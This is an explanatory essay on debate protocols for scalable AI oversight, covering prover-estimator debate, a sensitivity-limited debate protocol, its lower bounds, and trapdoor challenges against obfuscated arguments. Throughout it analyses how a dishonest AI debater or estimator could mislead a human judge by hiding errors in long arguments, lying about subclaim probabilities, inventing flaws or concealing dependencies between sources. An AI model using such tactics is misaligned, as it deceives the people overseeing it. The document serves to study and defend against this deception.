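The scoring rule penalizes false doubt only slightly. If an argument has 1,000 correct steps, a dishonest debater can give each one a 99.9% chance of being right. When the judge checks a step and finds it correct, the dishonest debater loses about 0.001 to an opponent who gave it 100%. An honest debater who doubts an obfuscated argument will usually lose the same amount, because the judge will usually check a correct step.

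### How the protocol works

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025, is built around these estimates. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show where those estimates are wrong.

A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with that probability. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
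2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can depend on one another, as with A and B above.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw each subclaim as true or false, then works out whether the main claim would hold. If the estimator gave the main claim 30%, it should come out true in about 30% of such draws. The prover bets on whether the estimate for the main claim was too low, too high or about right.
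5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. After the last split, a human judges the remaining subclaim directly, and the prover bets on the estimate for it.

Each bet pays the prover

stake × *s* × (result − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability and the result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it does not. The prover sets *s* to +1 if it thinks *p* is too low, −1 if it thinks *p* is too high, and 0 if it thinks *p* is about right. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

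Suppose ten subclaims contain one error that neither debater can locate, and the estimator gives each subclaim 90%. The prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, with a stake of 1. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. An honest prover can average more than zero, so the estimator has made the obfuscated argument less rewarding than telling the truth without finding the error.

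Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither its author nor the reviewer knows where they are. The reviewer only needs to give reasonable odds that each part is correct.

This would not work if the prover knew where the error was and the estimator did not, because the prover could then pick a sound subclaim every time and bet that 90% was too low. When a reader raised this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two debaters are the same or similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or its context. He expected a stronger or very different prover to find arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

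### Completeness: what an honest prover can earn

An honest prover also needs a stable argument. When a claim is split into subclaims, the estimates for the subclaims imply a probability for the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if this probability is always within ρ*e* of the truth when every subclaim estimate is within *e* of the truth. For example, if ρ is 2 and every subclaim estimate is off by at most 10 percentage points, the implied probability for the main claim is off by at most 20.

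The developer chooses ρ in advance. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next and reach 1 at the human check. If the debate has *d* rounds of splitting, the reward for the opening answer is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

The completeness theorem covers a prover that knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and has a ρ-stable argument. By telling the truth, it can ensure that

E[*V*(*x*)] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

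Here *x* is the question, *V*(*x*) is the prover's total score, and E is the average over the protocol's random draws. The result holds against any estimator, regardless of its computing power.

To see why, suppose the estimator understates the probability of a true claim by *e*. This saves it *e*/ρᵈ⁺¹ on the opening reward. To keep its next estimates consistent with the first, it has to misstate the probability of at least one subclaim by *e*/ρ or more. The prover picks that subclaim, and the estimator then has to misstate part of it by at least *e*/ρ². When the debate reaches the human check, the error is still at least *e*/ρᵈ and the stake is 1, so the prover collects at least *e*/ρᵈ, ρ times what the estimator saved. If the estimator starts telling the truth in an earlier round, the prover collects at least as much from the inconsistency.

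### Soundness: what a dishonest prover can earn

The soundness theorem limits how much a prover can gain by lying. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator for which

E[*V*(*x*)] ≤ P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

This average is over questions as well as random draws. *A*(*x*) is the prover's answer and *L*(*x*) is the right one, so P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The last term, η (eta), is a small allowance that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that always lies can therefore average at most η. This theorem does not require the prover's argument to be stable.

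A developer could use this to estimate how often the prover is right without knowing any of the answers. Suppose ρ is 2, there are three rounds of splitting, and η is 0.001. An honest prover with stable arguments can earn 1/16, or 0.0625. If the prover's average score is 0.06, the fraction of questions it answers correctly must be at least (0.06 − 0.001)/0.0625, or about 94%. This assumes the estimator is playing about as well as it can against this prover. If the estimator is badly trained, a high score is very weak evidence that the prover's answers are correct.

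The two theorems also limit how often the prover will be wrong after training. Suppose the prover has a stable argument on at least 99% of questions and knows all the answers it needs on at least 99%. If η is small enough and training comes close enough to the intended equilibrium, the prover will answer fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

### Why the estimator can keep up

Knowing which subclaims are true might require the estimator to factor a huge number. The soundness proof avoids this by requiring only that the prover cannot predict the errors in the estimates.

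The proof builds such an estimator step by step, starting with equal probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If the prover can predict the estimator's errors, the next step shifts the probabilities to correct them, and the process repeats for any other pattern the prover could exploit. This takes at most on the order of 2^*q*/δ² shifts, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split and δ is the advantage the prover may keep. Each shift uses something the prover can already compute, so the finished estimator consists of many calls to the prover plus some simple arithmetic.

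The number of calls and other operations grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. For a fixed number of subclaims per split, this grows much more slowly than the full argument can. But the factor 2^(3*q*) is already more than a billion when there are ten subclaims. The guarantee of comparable computation is therefore about how the cost grows on larger problems, and it does not mean that the estimator is cheap to run.

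The proof also does not show how to find this estimator. Choosing which way to shift the probabilities requires comparing them with the truth, which nobody can compute efficiently. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way, and it did not do so with the small models that Guan and Hou trained.

Li and colleagues point out two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a prover may still get away with lying on a few. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on what the prover is doing, sometimes in complicated ways. The protocol's designers recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the estimator has time to adapt.

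### A correct argument with ten parts

As an example of a sensitive argument, consider a claim that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Suppose first that the claim is false because of one hidden error. The honest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%. These probabilities are consistent if exactly one subclaim is false in every draw and each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one.

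Suppose the claim is true and all ten subclaims are correct. A dishonest estimator can give the same numbers. Its estimate for the main claim is then off by 100 percentage points, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10.

The table gives the prover's average reward when it answers yes in both cases. With one round of splitting and ρ set to 2, the opening reward is 1/4. In each case, the prover bets that any estimate below 100% is too low.

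| | False claim, honest estimator | True claim, dishonest estimator | True claim, honest estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the main claim | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Estimate for each subclaim | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Opening reward | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human check | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prover's total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

When the claim is true, the estimator loses 0.25 by being honest and only 0.1 by lying, so training will teach it to lie. The honest prover still earns more than a prover with an obfuscated argument, but less than it should.

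The gap almost disappears in a longer argument. Suppose the prover splits the claim three times, each time into ten parts that must all be true, giving 1,000 steps. The dishonest estimator gives the main claim 0%, then gives the parts 90%, 99% and 99.9% in successive rounds. All these estimates are consistent. At the human check, the prover earns 0.001, compared with the 0.0625 it would have earned against an honest estimator.

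If η is also 0.001, the honest prover is guaranteed no more than a lying one might earn, so training no longer clearly favours the truth. Anyone who relied on the estimator's answer would also reject a true claim, so the symmetry objection applies here too.

### What the growing stakes can do

The dishonest estimator succeeds here because the developer set ρ to 2, while an argument whose ten parts must all be true has a ρ of 10. If the developer sets ρ to 10, the stakes grow quickly enough to make lying a bad strategy. With three rounds of splitting, the estimator saves 0.0001 on the opening reward by lying but loses 0.001 at the human check.

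The honest prover is then safe in theory, but the rewards are so small that a useful training signal requires on the order of ρᵈ = 10³ = 1,000 debates. The argument has the same number of steps, so the developer could have checked every step instead.

Stability limits this problem by forcing the estimator to tell a larger lie. Suppose the main claim holds unless at least five of its ten subclaims are false. An estimator that gives the main claim a probability of 0% must make at least five subclaims false in every draw, so it has to give at least one subclaim a probability of 50% or less. If all ten subclaims are true, the prover picks that one and gains at least 0.5. With one round of splitting and ρ set to 2, the estimator saves only 0.25 by lying.

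This argument does have a ρ of 2. If every split in a three-round debate has this form, the number of debates needed is on the order of 2³, or 8, even though the full argument has 1,000 steps. The protocol needs fewer debates because ρ is smaller than the number of subclaims. If an argument splits into only two parts and both must be true, ρ is also 2, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates.

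### The corrected definition of stability

The definition of ρ used here comes from a July 2026 revision of the protocol. The original definition measured errors in the estimator's conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the second subclaim given that the first is true. It also required ρ to be less than 1, so that the error in the main claim was always smaller than the largest error in these probabilities.

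This missed the kind of lie in the ten-part example, where the dishonest estimator gives the first subclaim 90%, the second about 89% if the first is true, and so on down to 0% for the tenth if the first nine are true. The original definition treated that last estimate as an error of 100 points. If every conditional estimate had been within 10 points of the truth, the main claim would have had a probability of at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

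But this large error is hard to exploit, because under the estimator's probabilities the first nine subclaims are all true in only 10% of draws. The revised definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim, which is 90%, and allows for an estimator that coordinates its errors. Errors can then grow from the subclaims to the main claim, so ρ is at least 1. Li and colleagues show that this ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure of how thinly errors can be spread and still change an outcome.

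### Does this solve the original problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without a stable argument, the protocol may reject an honest prover's argument and withhold its reward, but a dishonest prover still gains almost nothing by lying.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the accompanying paper's title a bit misleading because it refers to avoiding obfuscation.

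Jacob Pfau asked why Barnes saw so little reason to update, and suggested two explanations. Barnes might have already known that obfuscated arguments should be a problem only for completeness, though Pfau thought the work should still be significant news to most people who had heard of the problem. Or Barnes might doubt that the estimator would be practical, since the proof shows only that a small enough one exists.

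Barnes replied that the problem posed in the 2020 post had always been one of completeness. Barnes also did not think the new protocol solved the post's examples.

The definition of stability supports Barnes's view of the examples. In the RSA-2048 debate, a prover that denies the number has factors can no longer win by hiding the error among many ranges. But the honest side's proof that the primality test works is also conjunctive. If the prover splits it into two parts that must both be right, and keeps splitting the parts the same way, the number of debates needed grows as fast as the number of steps. This may be tolerable for the primality proof because it is short. It would be much less tolerable for the physics arguments, which were long and also fairly conjunctive.

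Pfau also has a point, because the protocol can accept a long argument if the argument is stable and the prover knows the answers to its subclaims. It also stops a dishonest prover from winning by splitting an easy question into subclaims that nobody can settle.

### How often is there a stable argument?

The protocol gives the prover a reason to look for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that how fast the stakes grow determines how stable the prover's argument must be, because a truthful answer with a less stable argument may not earn the full reward. A prover that could use either one long chain of reasoning or several independent lines of evidence should learn to use the evidence. But no reward can help if every argument the prover can find is unstable.

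Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that humans judge at the end. The construction adapts John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. It also requires some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell. For example, three newspaper reports of an event may look like three pieces of evidence but all come from the same witness.

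Independent evidence alone is not enough. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that these two requirements trade off against each other. The key factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest while exploring the argument. Any structure in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, is unstable.

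Irving added that the prover must also know how to answer the subclaims. Otherwise, it could use an algebraic technique to rewrite a problem so that it contains a lot of redundancy. The new version would have plenty of independent evidence, but the prover might be unable to work out what that evidence was.

Barnes thought it was fairly easy to find things a model might have learned without having a compact and stable argument for them. One example, which Barnes credits to Christiano, is unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without training on translated texts. But such cases may be rare.

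The protocol's designers suggest that questions might fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, so debaters could write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Prover-estimator debate could then handle scientific claims that rest on many noisy observations. Researchers who combine many studies' results already test for something like stability by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. But many practical arguments mix both kinds of reasoning. For example, an argument that a program is secure may depend on every part of the code and also on judgments about how people will use it, and nobody can write those judgments in Lean.

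Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments can be found. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that was also correct, so checking the logic would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, as a researcher might when advising someone on what to try next.

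Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for these questions. An honest debater might point out that the theorem appears earlier in the same chapter and that the usual proof relies on it. But both facts could come from the same convention about how to teach the subject, in which case one unusual choice by the textbook's author would make both misleading.

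## Can an objection to an argument's structure be checked by calculation?

In prover-estimator debate, a sensitive argument loses indirectly, because the estimator is penalized too little for lying about its subclaims. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues instead let the second debater object to the sensitivity directly. The debater can defeat an argument by showing that errors in its subclaims could too easily overturn the conclusion, and this objection can be checked by calculation.

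When debaters could freely object that an argument was too complex, they could defeat any long argument, because the judge had no way to refute the objection. The new objection always fails against an argument within a limit that the developer sets in advance, however persuasive the debater who raises it. The calculation uses only the argument's structure and the answers its author has given, so nobody has to know whether those answers are true.

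### How the debate runs

Li and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a combining rule, which turns answers to subclaims into an answer to the main claim. In their example, an AI agent has done social science research, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions. The rule is that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Each paper gives one subclaim.

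Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the combining rule, her answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the current claim. Otherwise she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. If it is within the limit, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice defends her answer to that subclaim in the next round.

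After the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which subclaims are true or estimate how likely they are.

### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of those 66 answers would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one wrong answer is enough. One wrong answer is also enough if the rule requires all 99 subclaims to be true.

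Fractional block sensitivity turns this difference into a number, ρ. A block is any set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to everything in it would reverse the conclusion. In the 66-paper argument, any 17 of the supporting papers form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0. For any one subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight possible:

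ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*), where Σ *w*(*B*) over the blocks containing *i* is at most 1 for every subclaim *i*.

When 50 papers support the conclusion and one error is enough to overturn it, each paper is a sensitive block by itself. Each can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. With 66 supporting papers, the blocks are bigger and have to overlap. If the 66 papers are arranged in a circle, there are 66 runs of 17 neighbours, and each paper is in 17 of them. Giving each run a weight of 1/17 brings every paper to its maximum of 1, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

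This is a linear program, a type of problem in which both the goal and the limits are simple sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0 on each subclaim instead of each block, and looks for the smallest total:

ρ = min Σ *t*(*i*), where Σ *t*(*i*) over the subclaims in *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

The two programs always give the same ρ. In the 66-paper argument, each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17, so every block of 17 papers has a weight of 1, and the total is again 66/17.

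| Alice's argument | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Dual weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority decides | 17 | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority decides | 1 | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| 99 of 99 true, all required | 1 | 1 on each of the 99 | 99 |

The papers that Alice counts as unsupportive get no weight, because correcting a mistake about one of them would only strengthen her conclusion.

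The two programs also let each debater prove their point. Bob can list blocks and their weights, and anyone can check that each block reverses the conclusion, that no subclaim carries more than 1, and that the total is above the limit. Alice can reply with weights on subclaims. If both lists follow the rules, Bob's total can never exceed Alice's:

Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ Σ *w*(*B*) × (total *t* in *B*) = Σ *t*(*i*) × (total *w* on *i*) ≤ Σ *t*(*i*).

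So if Alice's argument is within the limit, Bob cannot make a valid list that says otherwise.

Sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. Suppose a program is secure only if all 99 of its parts are. If Alice says it is secure, ρ is 99. If she says that only part 14 has a flaw and the program is therefore insecure, ρ is 1, since only a mistake about part 14 could overturn her conclusion. She can invent a flaw and still pass the calculation, but Bob will then pick part 14 every time.

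### Where Bob looks for the lie

Bob also uses the dual weights to choose which subclaim to examine, picking subclaim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. In the 66-paper argument, this means he picks one of the 66 supporting papers at random.

Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Her answers lead to it under the agreed rule, so some of them must be wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would reverse the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights add up to ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. This lower bound is 17/66, or about 26%, in the 66-paper argument, 2% in the 50-paper argument, and about 1% when all 99 subclaims are required.

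Exaggerating does not solve Alice's problem. If she says that all 99 papers support a false conclusion, ρ falls to about 2, but at least 50 of her answers are wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one at least 51% of the time.

These weights come from earlier research on how much of an untrusted proof a checker has to read. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Scott Aaronson described a checker who looks at each item independently with its own fixed probability. If those probabilities are the dual weights, the checker looks at ρ items on average, according to *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). For the 66-paper argument, that is about four papers, and the checker finds at least one of 17 wrong answers 64% of the time. When all 99 subclaims are required, the checker has to look at every one.

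If Bob picks a wrong answer, Alice starts the next round defending a false claim, and the same reasoning applies again. After *d* rounds, the chance that she has lost is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × ... × 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

The next table assumes three rounds of splitting and the same form for every split in the tree. The full tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves in each case. Each debate ends with at most one human verdict.

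| Form of every split | ρ³ | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, majority decides | 59 | 174 |
| 50 of 99, majority decides | 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| 99 of 99, all required | 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

For the first argument, 174 verdicts replace a search through almost a million leaves. For the last argument, random debates take about three times as many verdicts as reading every leaf once, so the protocol does not help there.

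### Honesty as the best strategy

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer is right, and she can split each claim within the limit and correctly answer every subclaim she meets, she wins every debate whatever Bob does. They also prove that if her answer is wrong and Bob follows the procedure, she loses each debate with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ whatever she does. Repeating the debate about ρᵈ log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question, makes a wrong answer very unlikely to win every time.

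This makes honesty a dominant strategy. Unlike the estimator in prover-estimator debate, Bob can use one procedure that works against every opponent, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

But a single debate gives only a weak signal. With three rounds and the 66-of-99 form, an honest Alice always wins, but a dishonest one may win up to 98.3% of the time. Li and colleagues did not train any models with the protocol, so we don't know how well models would learn from such a small difference.

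### Could another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. A liar can use the block weights to choose where to hide errors, much as a checker uses the dual weights to choose where to look. No matter how the checker spreads their checks over the subclaims, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of them. A liar whose errors are all in that block is as hard to catch as possible.

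As mentioned earlier, their bound covers judges who adapt their checks as they go and have an honest Bob's help. These judges can also see the whole argument tree and talk to Alice. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge and Bob together ask for *m* human verdicts. Then there is a set of errors that would reverse the conclusion but change the judge's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. In terms of the two error rates,

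false rejection + false acceptance ≥ 1 − *m*/ρᵈ.

For the 1,000-step argument, treated as a single split with ρ = 1,000, 20 checks give the same 98% as before. To keep both error rates at 5% or less, the judge needs at least 0.9ρᵈ verdicts. With three rounds, the minimum is 53 verdicts for the 66-of-99 form and about 873,000 when every subclaim is required. The new protocol uses 174 debates, about three times the minimum of 53.

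The bound assumes, among other things, that the judge can use human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how much this assumption can matter. They study protocols with a single AI and no opponent, in which the judge checks some of the answers that a computation relies on. If the answers follow a certain kind of algebraic pattern, one check is enough, even when every answer affects the result. A database can be put into this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgement could be, because someone would essentially have to read the code behind that judgement.

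The proof also assumes that the questions at the leaves are all different. If 99 required subclaims reduce to the same question, one verdict settles them all. The proof also treats the argument tree as fixed, so the bound doesn't rule out finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

Finally, the bound counts both Bob's questions and the judge's, and Bob can learn where the errors are only by asking questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts only how much of the debate transcript the judge has to read, and finds that very little is enough. The two results are compatible because Bob can lead the judge straight to an error he already knows about, but the search can be very long if he has to find the error through human verdicts.

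### The price of a looser limit

Any remedy that meets these assumptions, including the charges, fines and default verdicts discussed earlier, has the same trade-off. A developer can accept more true but sensitive arguments by raising the limit, but then needs more checking to keep false ones out. Doubling the limit doubles the checking in a single round and multiplies it by eight in three rounds.

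For a majority vote over 99 subclaims, *m* of which are true, ρ is *m*/(*m* − 49). The table shows what different limits on ρ would allow.

| Limit on ρ | Smallest majority admitted | Limit cubed, the scale of checking over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 of 99 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 of 99 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 52 of 99 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 50 of 99 | 125,000 |
| 99 | 50 of 99, and arguments that need all 99 | 970,299 |

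The first increase, from 4 to 10, and the increase from 20 to 50 each multiply the work by about 16. The first allows much narrower majorities, but the second adds only majorities of 50 and 51.

Using the same sensitivity limit in every round requires more checking than necessary when an argument has both sensitive and stable splits. Suppose a program is secure only if all 99 parts are, but the evidence for each part has the 66-of-99 form over two more rounds. A limit of 99 in every round would require checking on the scale of 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, debates. But the chance of catching a lie depends on the product of the sensitivities along the path, which is 99 × 3.9 × 3.9, or about 1,500. A developer could therefore limit the product instead, allowing Alice one sensitive split if the others are stable.

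### True arguments above the limit

A true argument still loses if it is above the limit. If the limit is 4, Bob can defeat a correct 1,000-step proof by listing five steps and showing that an error in any one of them would overturn the conclusion. A dishonest Bob can do this without saying anything false about the proof's structure. The symmetry objection therefore still applies to sensitive arguments, although Alice can now calculate in advance whether hers is sensitive.

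The limit can also tempt Alice to lie when her conclusion is true. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her conclusion and the limit is 4. If she reports 50, she loses at once. If she claims 66, she passes the calculation, and in a debate with one round Bob finds one of her 16 false answers only 24% of the time. Repeating the debate removes most of this temptation, since she would win ten in a row only about 6% of the time.

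Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for arguments that rest on imprecise human judgements. Small doubts about each step compound, so a judge has good reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on 99 such judgements, even without a dishonest debater. This reasoning is less convincing for mathematics or software, where each step can be far more reliable and one wrong step can ruin the result.

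### When the human judge makes mistakes

The theorems assume that the human verdicts are right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. In practice, repeating a debate gives the human more chances to make a mistake. If 1% of verdicts are wrong at random, an honest Alice has a 17% chance of winning all 174 debates in the earlier example.

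The developer could let Alice lose a few debates. But an honest Alice would then lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one perhaps only 2.7%, so it would take several hundred debates to tell them apart reliably. More debates would not help if people consistently misjudge the same questions.

Wrong verdicts can also do lasting harm in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn what the judge considers correct. If the debaters would make at most *M* mistakes while learning from correct verdicts, then in some cases *k* wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to *M* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, the number would be about *k* plus some smaller terms.

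Chen and colleagues suggest guarding against human error by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each verdict more reliable, but it doesn't make a sensitive argument stable. If the conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims, one false subclaim still overturns it even when three people judge each one, and a checker still has to look at all 99.

### Disputes about how the subclaims combine

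The calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the supporting papers play the same role. It can be much harder for an arbitrary combining rule. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives a method for calculating block sensitivity, a version of the measure that counts only non-overlapping blocks. The method starts from a table of the rule's result for every possible set of answers. This table has 1,024 rows for ten subclaims and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. Li and colleagues therefore assume a simple rule that everyone accepts from the start.

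That assumption leaves room for a different kind of dishonesty. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters in their physics experiments often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Bob's random checks would find no error in such an argument, because every subclaim is true. Barnes and colleagues let debaters object to an argument's overall structure as well as to particular claims.

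In the new protocol, the combining rule is supposed to reject any split that does not settle the main claim, and the debater who proposed the split then loses. People must be able to verify easily that the rule does this. Li and colleagues allow the rule to reject some correct splits that are hard to verify, which creates another way for true arguments to lose. If a person decides which splits are clear enough, a dishonest Bob can argue that a correct one is too obscure, which is again a complexity objection that no linear program can settle.

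Making the link between the papers and the conclusion a separate subclaim can limit the problem. Alice would then have to defend the claim that a majority of these papers is enough to justify the assumption. A mistake about this claim would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the claim adds exactly 1 to ρ, raising it from 3.9 to 4.9 in the 66-paper argument. To stay within a limit of 4, Alice would need 74 supporting papers instead of 66. Bob can then direct the debate to the disputed link, but this helps only if a human can judge the link or Alice can split it into simpler claims without exceeding the limit.

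Whether the evidence is independent can be just as hard to settle. Suppose 20 of the 66 supporting papers use the same dataset. If each paper counts separately, ρ is 3.9, which is below a limit of 4, so the argument passes. If the 20 papers count as one source, there are 80 sources, and 47 of them support the conclusion. Seven errors would then overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 47/7, or about 6.7, and the argument fails. A dishonest Alice can therefore get a weak argument under the limit by hiding the connection between the papers. Bob, if he is dishonest, can claim a connection that doesn't exist and push a sound argument over the limit.

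## Can a debater show that any flaw in an argument would have been found?

A correct argument above the sensitivity limit loses, even if its author is sure of every step. It could win if the judge had better evidence than a few spot checks. The author might show that an opponent would have found any error, write out every step so that an objector has to name a wrong one, or have a computer check the mathematical steps.

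The first approach depends on one number, the probability *f* that the opponent would find the error in a flawed argument. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and the opponent, after a real search, finds nothing. The probability that the argument is correct is then

1 / (2 − *f*).

If *f* is 90%, the judge ends at 91%, compared with 50.5% after 20 random checks that find no error.

In the RSA-2048 debate, *f* is high for the primality proof and close to zero for the claims about ranges of factors. With the protocol that Barnes hoped for in 2025, the judge could tell which of these cases they are in. However, a model might also know things that it can't support with an argument a person could follow.

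The judge needs a hard-to-fake test of the debaters' ability to find errors, because the judge can't rely on what they say about *f*. A dishonest opponent of a true argument will say that nobody could find an error in anything so complicated, and the author of an obfuscated argument will say that any error would be obvious.

### A similar problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) proposes such a test. The challenger makes up a problem like the ones in the argument, but builds it around a solution, called a trapdoor, that only the challenger knows.

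Suppose an argument's author claims that a huge number has no prime factor in any of 1,000 ranges. The challenger secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and shows the product to a fresh copy of the author. If the copy also claims that no range contains a factor, the challenger can disprove the claim by revealing a factor that lies in one of them.

The debate would run like this:

1. The author writes out an argument, including an answer to each question it depends on.
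2. The challenger either disputes one of those answers or makes up a related question with a trapdoor.
3. If the challenger makes up a question, a fresh copy of the author answers it without having seen the debate.
4. If the copy gets it wrong, the challenger can continue the debate on the made-up question. If the copy gets it right, the challenger has to dispute an answer in the original argument.

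The copy must be fresh because an author who remembered the original number would recognize the new one as a test. If the debaters are copies of the same model and one can reliably answer such questions, the other could probably also have spotted a wrong answer.

The proposal requires the challenger to be able to make questions with known answers, even when those questions are too hard to solve from scratch. It also requires that the author be unable to tell these questions from the ones that normally come up. For example, if the challenger always chose primes of an unusual size, a dishonest author could learn to be honest about those numbers and keep bluffing about the rest.

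### A problem with no trapdoor

Factoring meets the first condition because multiplying two primes is easy. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled output that nobody knows how to reverse.

The author receives a random string *x* and has to find a second string *w* such that hashing the two together gives a required output. Anyone can check a proposed *w* by computing the hash once, but the challenger can't make a solved example more easily than the author can solve one. If the required output is 80 binary zeros, for example, either of them would need about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, attempts.

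A small change, specifying the output *y* in the question as well, makes a trapdoor possible. The challenger can choose *x* and *w* at random, compute their hash and call the result *y*. The author sees an ordinary-looking *x* and *y*, while the challenger already knows the answer, *w*. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the trapdoor is possible because the challenger is free to choose the output. Some other hard problems allow something similar. For instance, a challenger can hide a group of mutually connected points in a network by adding the links between them.

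They also considered a general condition that would guarantee trapdoors. The condition is that for every question asking for something that passes a test, the debaters are about as likely to face a question asking for something that fails it. The challenger could then pick a candidate at random, check whether it passes, and ask whichever question the candidate answers.

Showing that any flaw would have been found would require debaters to solve problems that are far too hard. For example, a computer can easily find a route of at most 100 kilometres between two towns. The opposite question asks for a route of more than 100 kilometres that visits no place twice. No known method answers such questions efficiently on every large map, so an honest author who could answer the first kind of question would fail on the second.

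### Answering "I don't know"

A reader asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know". That answer would be true for the challenger's new number, and the original author could still claim to know the factors of the first one. The judge could count that answer against the author only if there were some reason to think the two problems were equally hard.

The researchers conceded this in their reply. They needed an argument linking the difficulty of the two problems, but did not know how to state such an assumption in a useful form, so they could not make the protocol work. They mentioned another protocol with better properties, probably the prover-estimator debate they presented a year later.

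A loose assumption about difficulty would also help dishonest challengers. Suppose the author does know the factors of the first number, perhaps because they appeared in its training data. The copy can't factor the new number and says so. A true argument loses if the judge counts this against the author, but if the judge ignores it, a debater with an obfuscated argument can escape by giving the same answer.

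The challenger gains another advantage by choosing the problem. Suppose an honest author can solve 99% of the problems of a certain kind. A challenger running the same model can make up 100 of them, try each one without looking at the solution, and submit one that it fails to solve. The challenger has a 63% chance of finding at least one such problem in the batch. The rules could limit this by having the challenger build a single problem from random numbers supplied by someone else. An honest author would then fail only about one challenge in a hundred.

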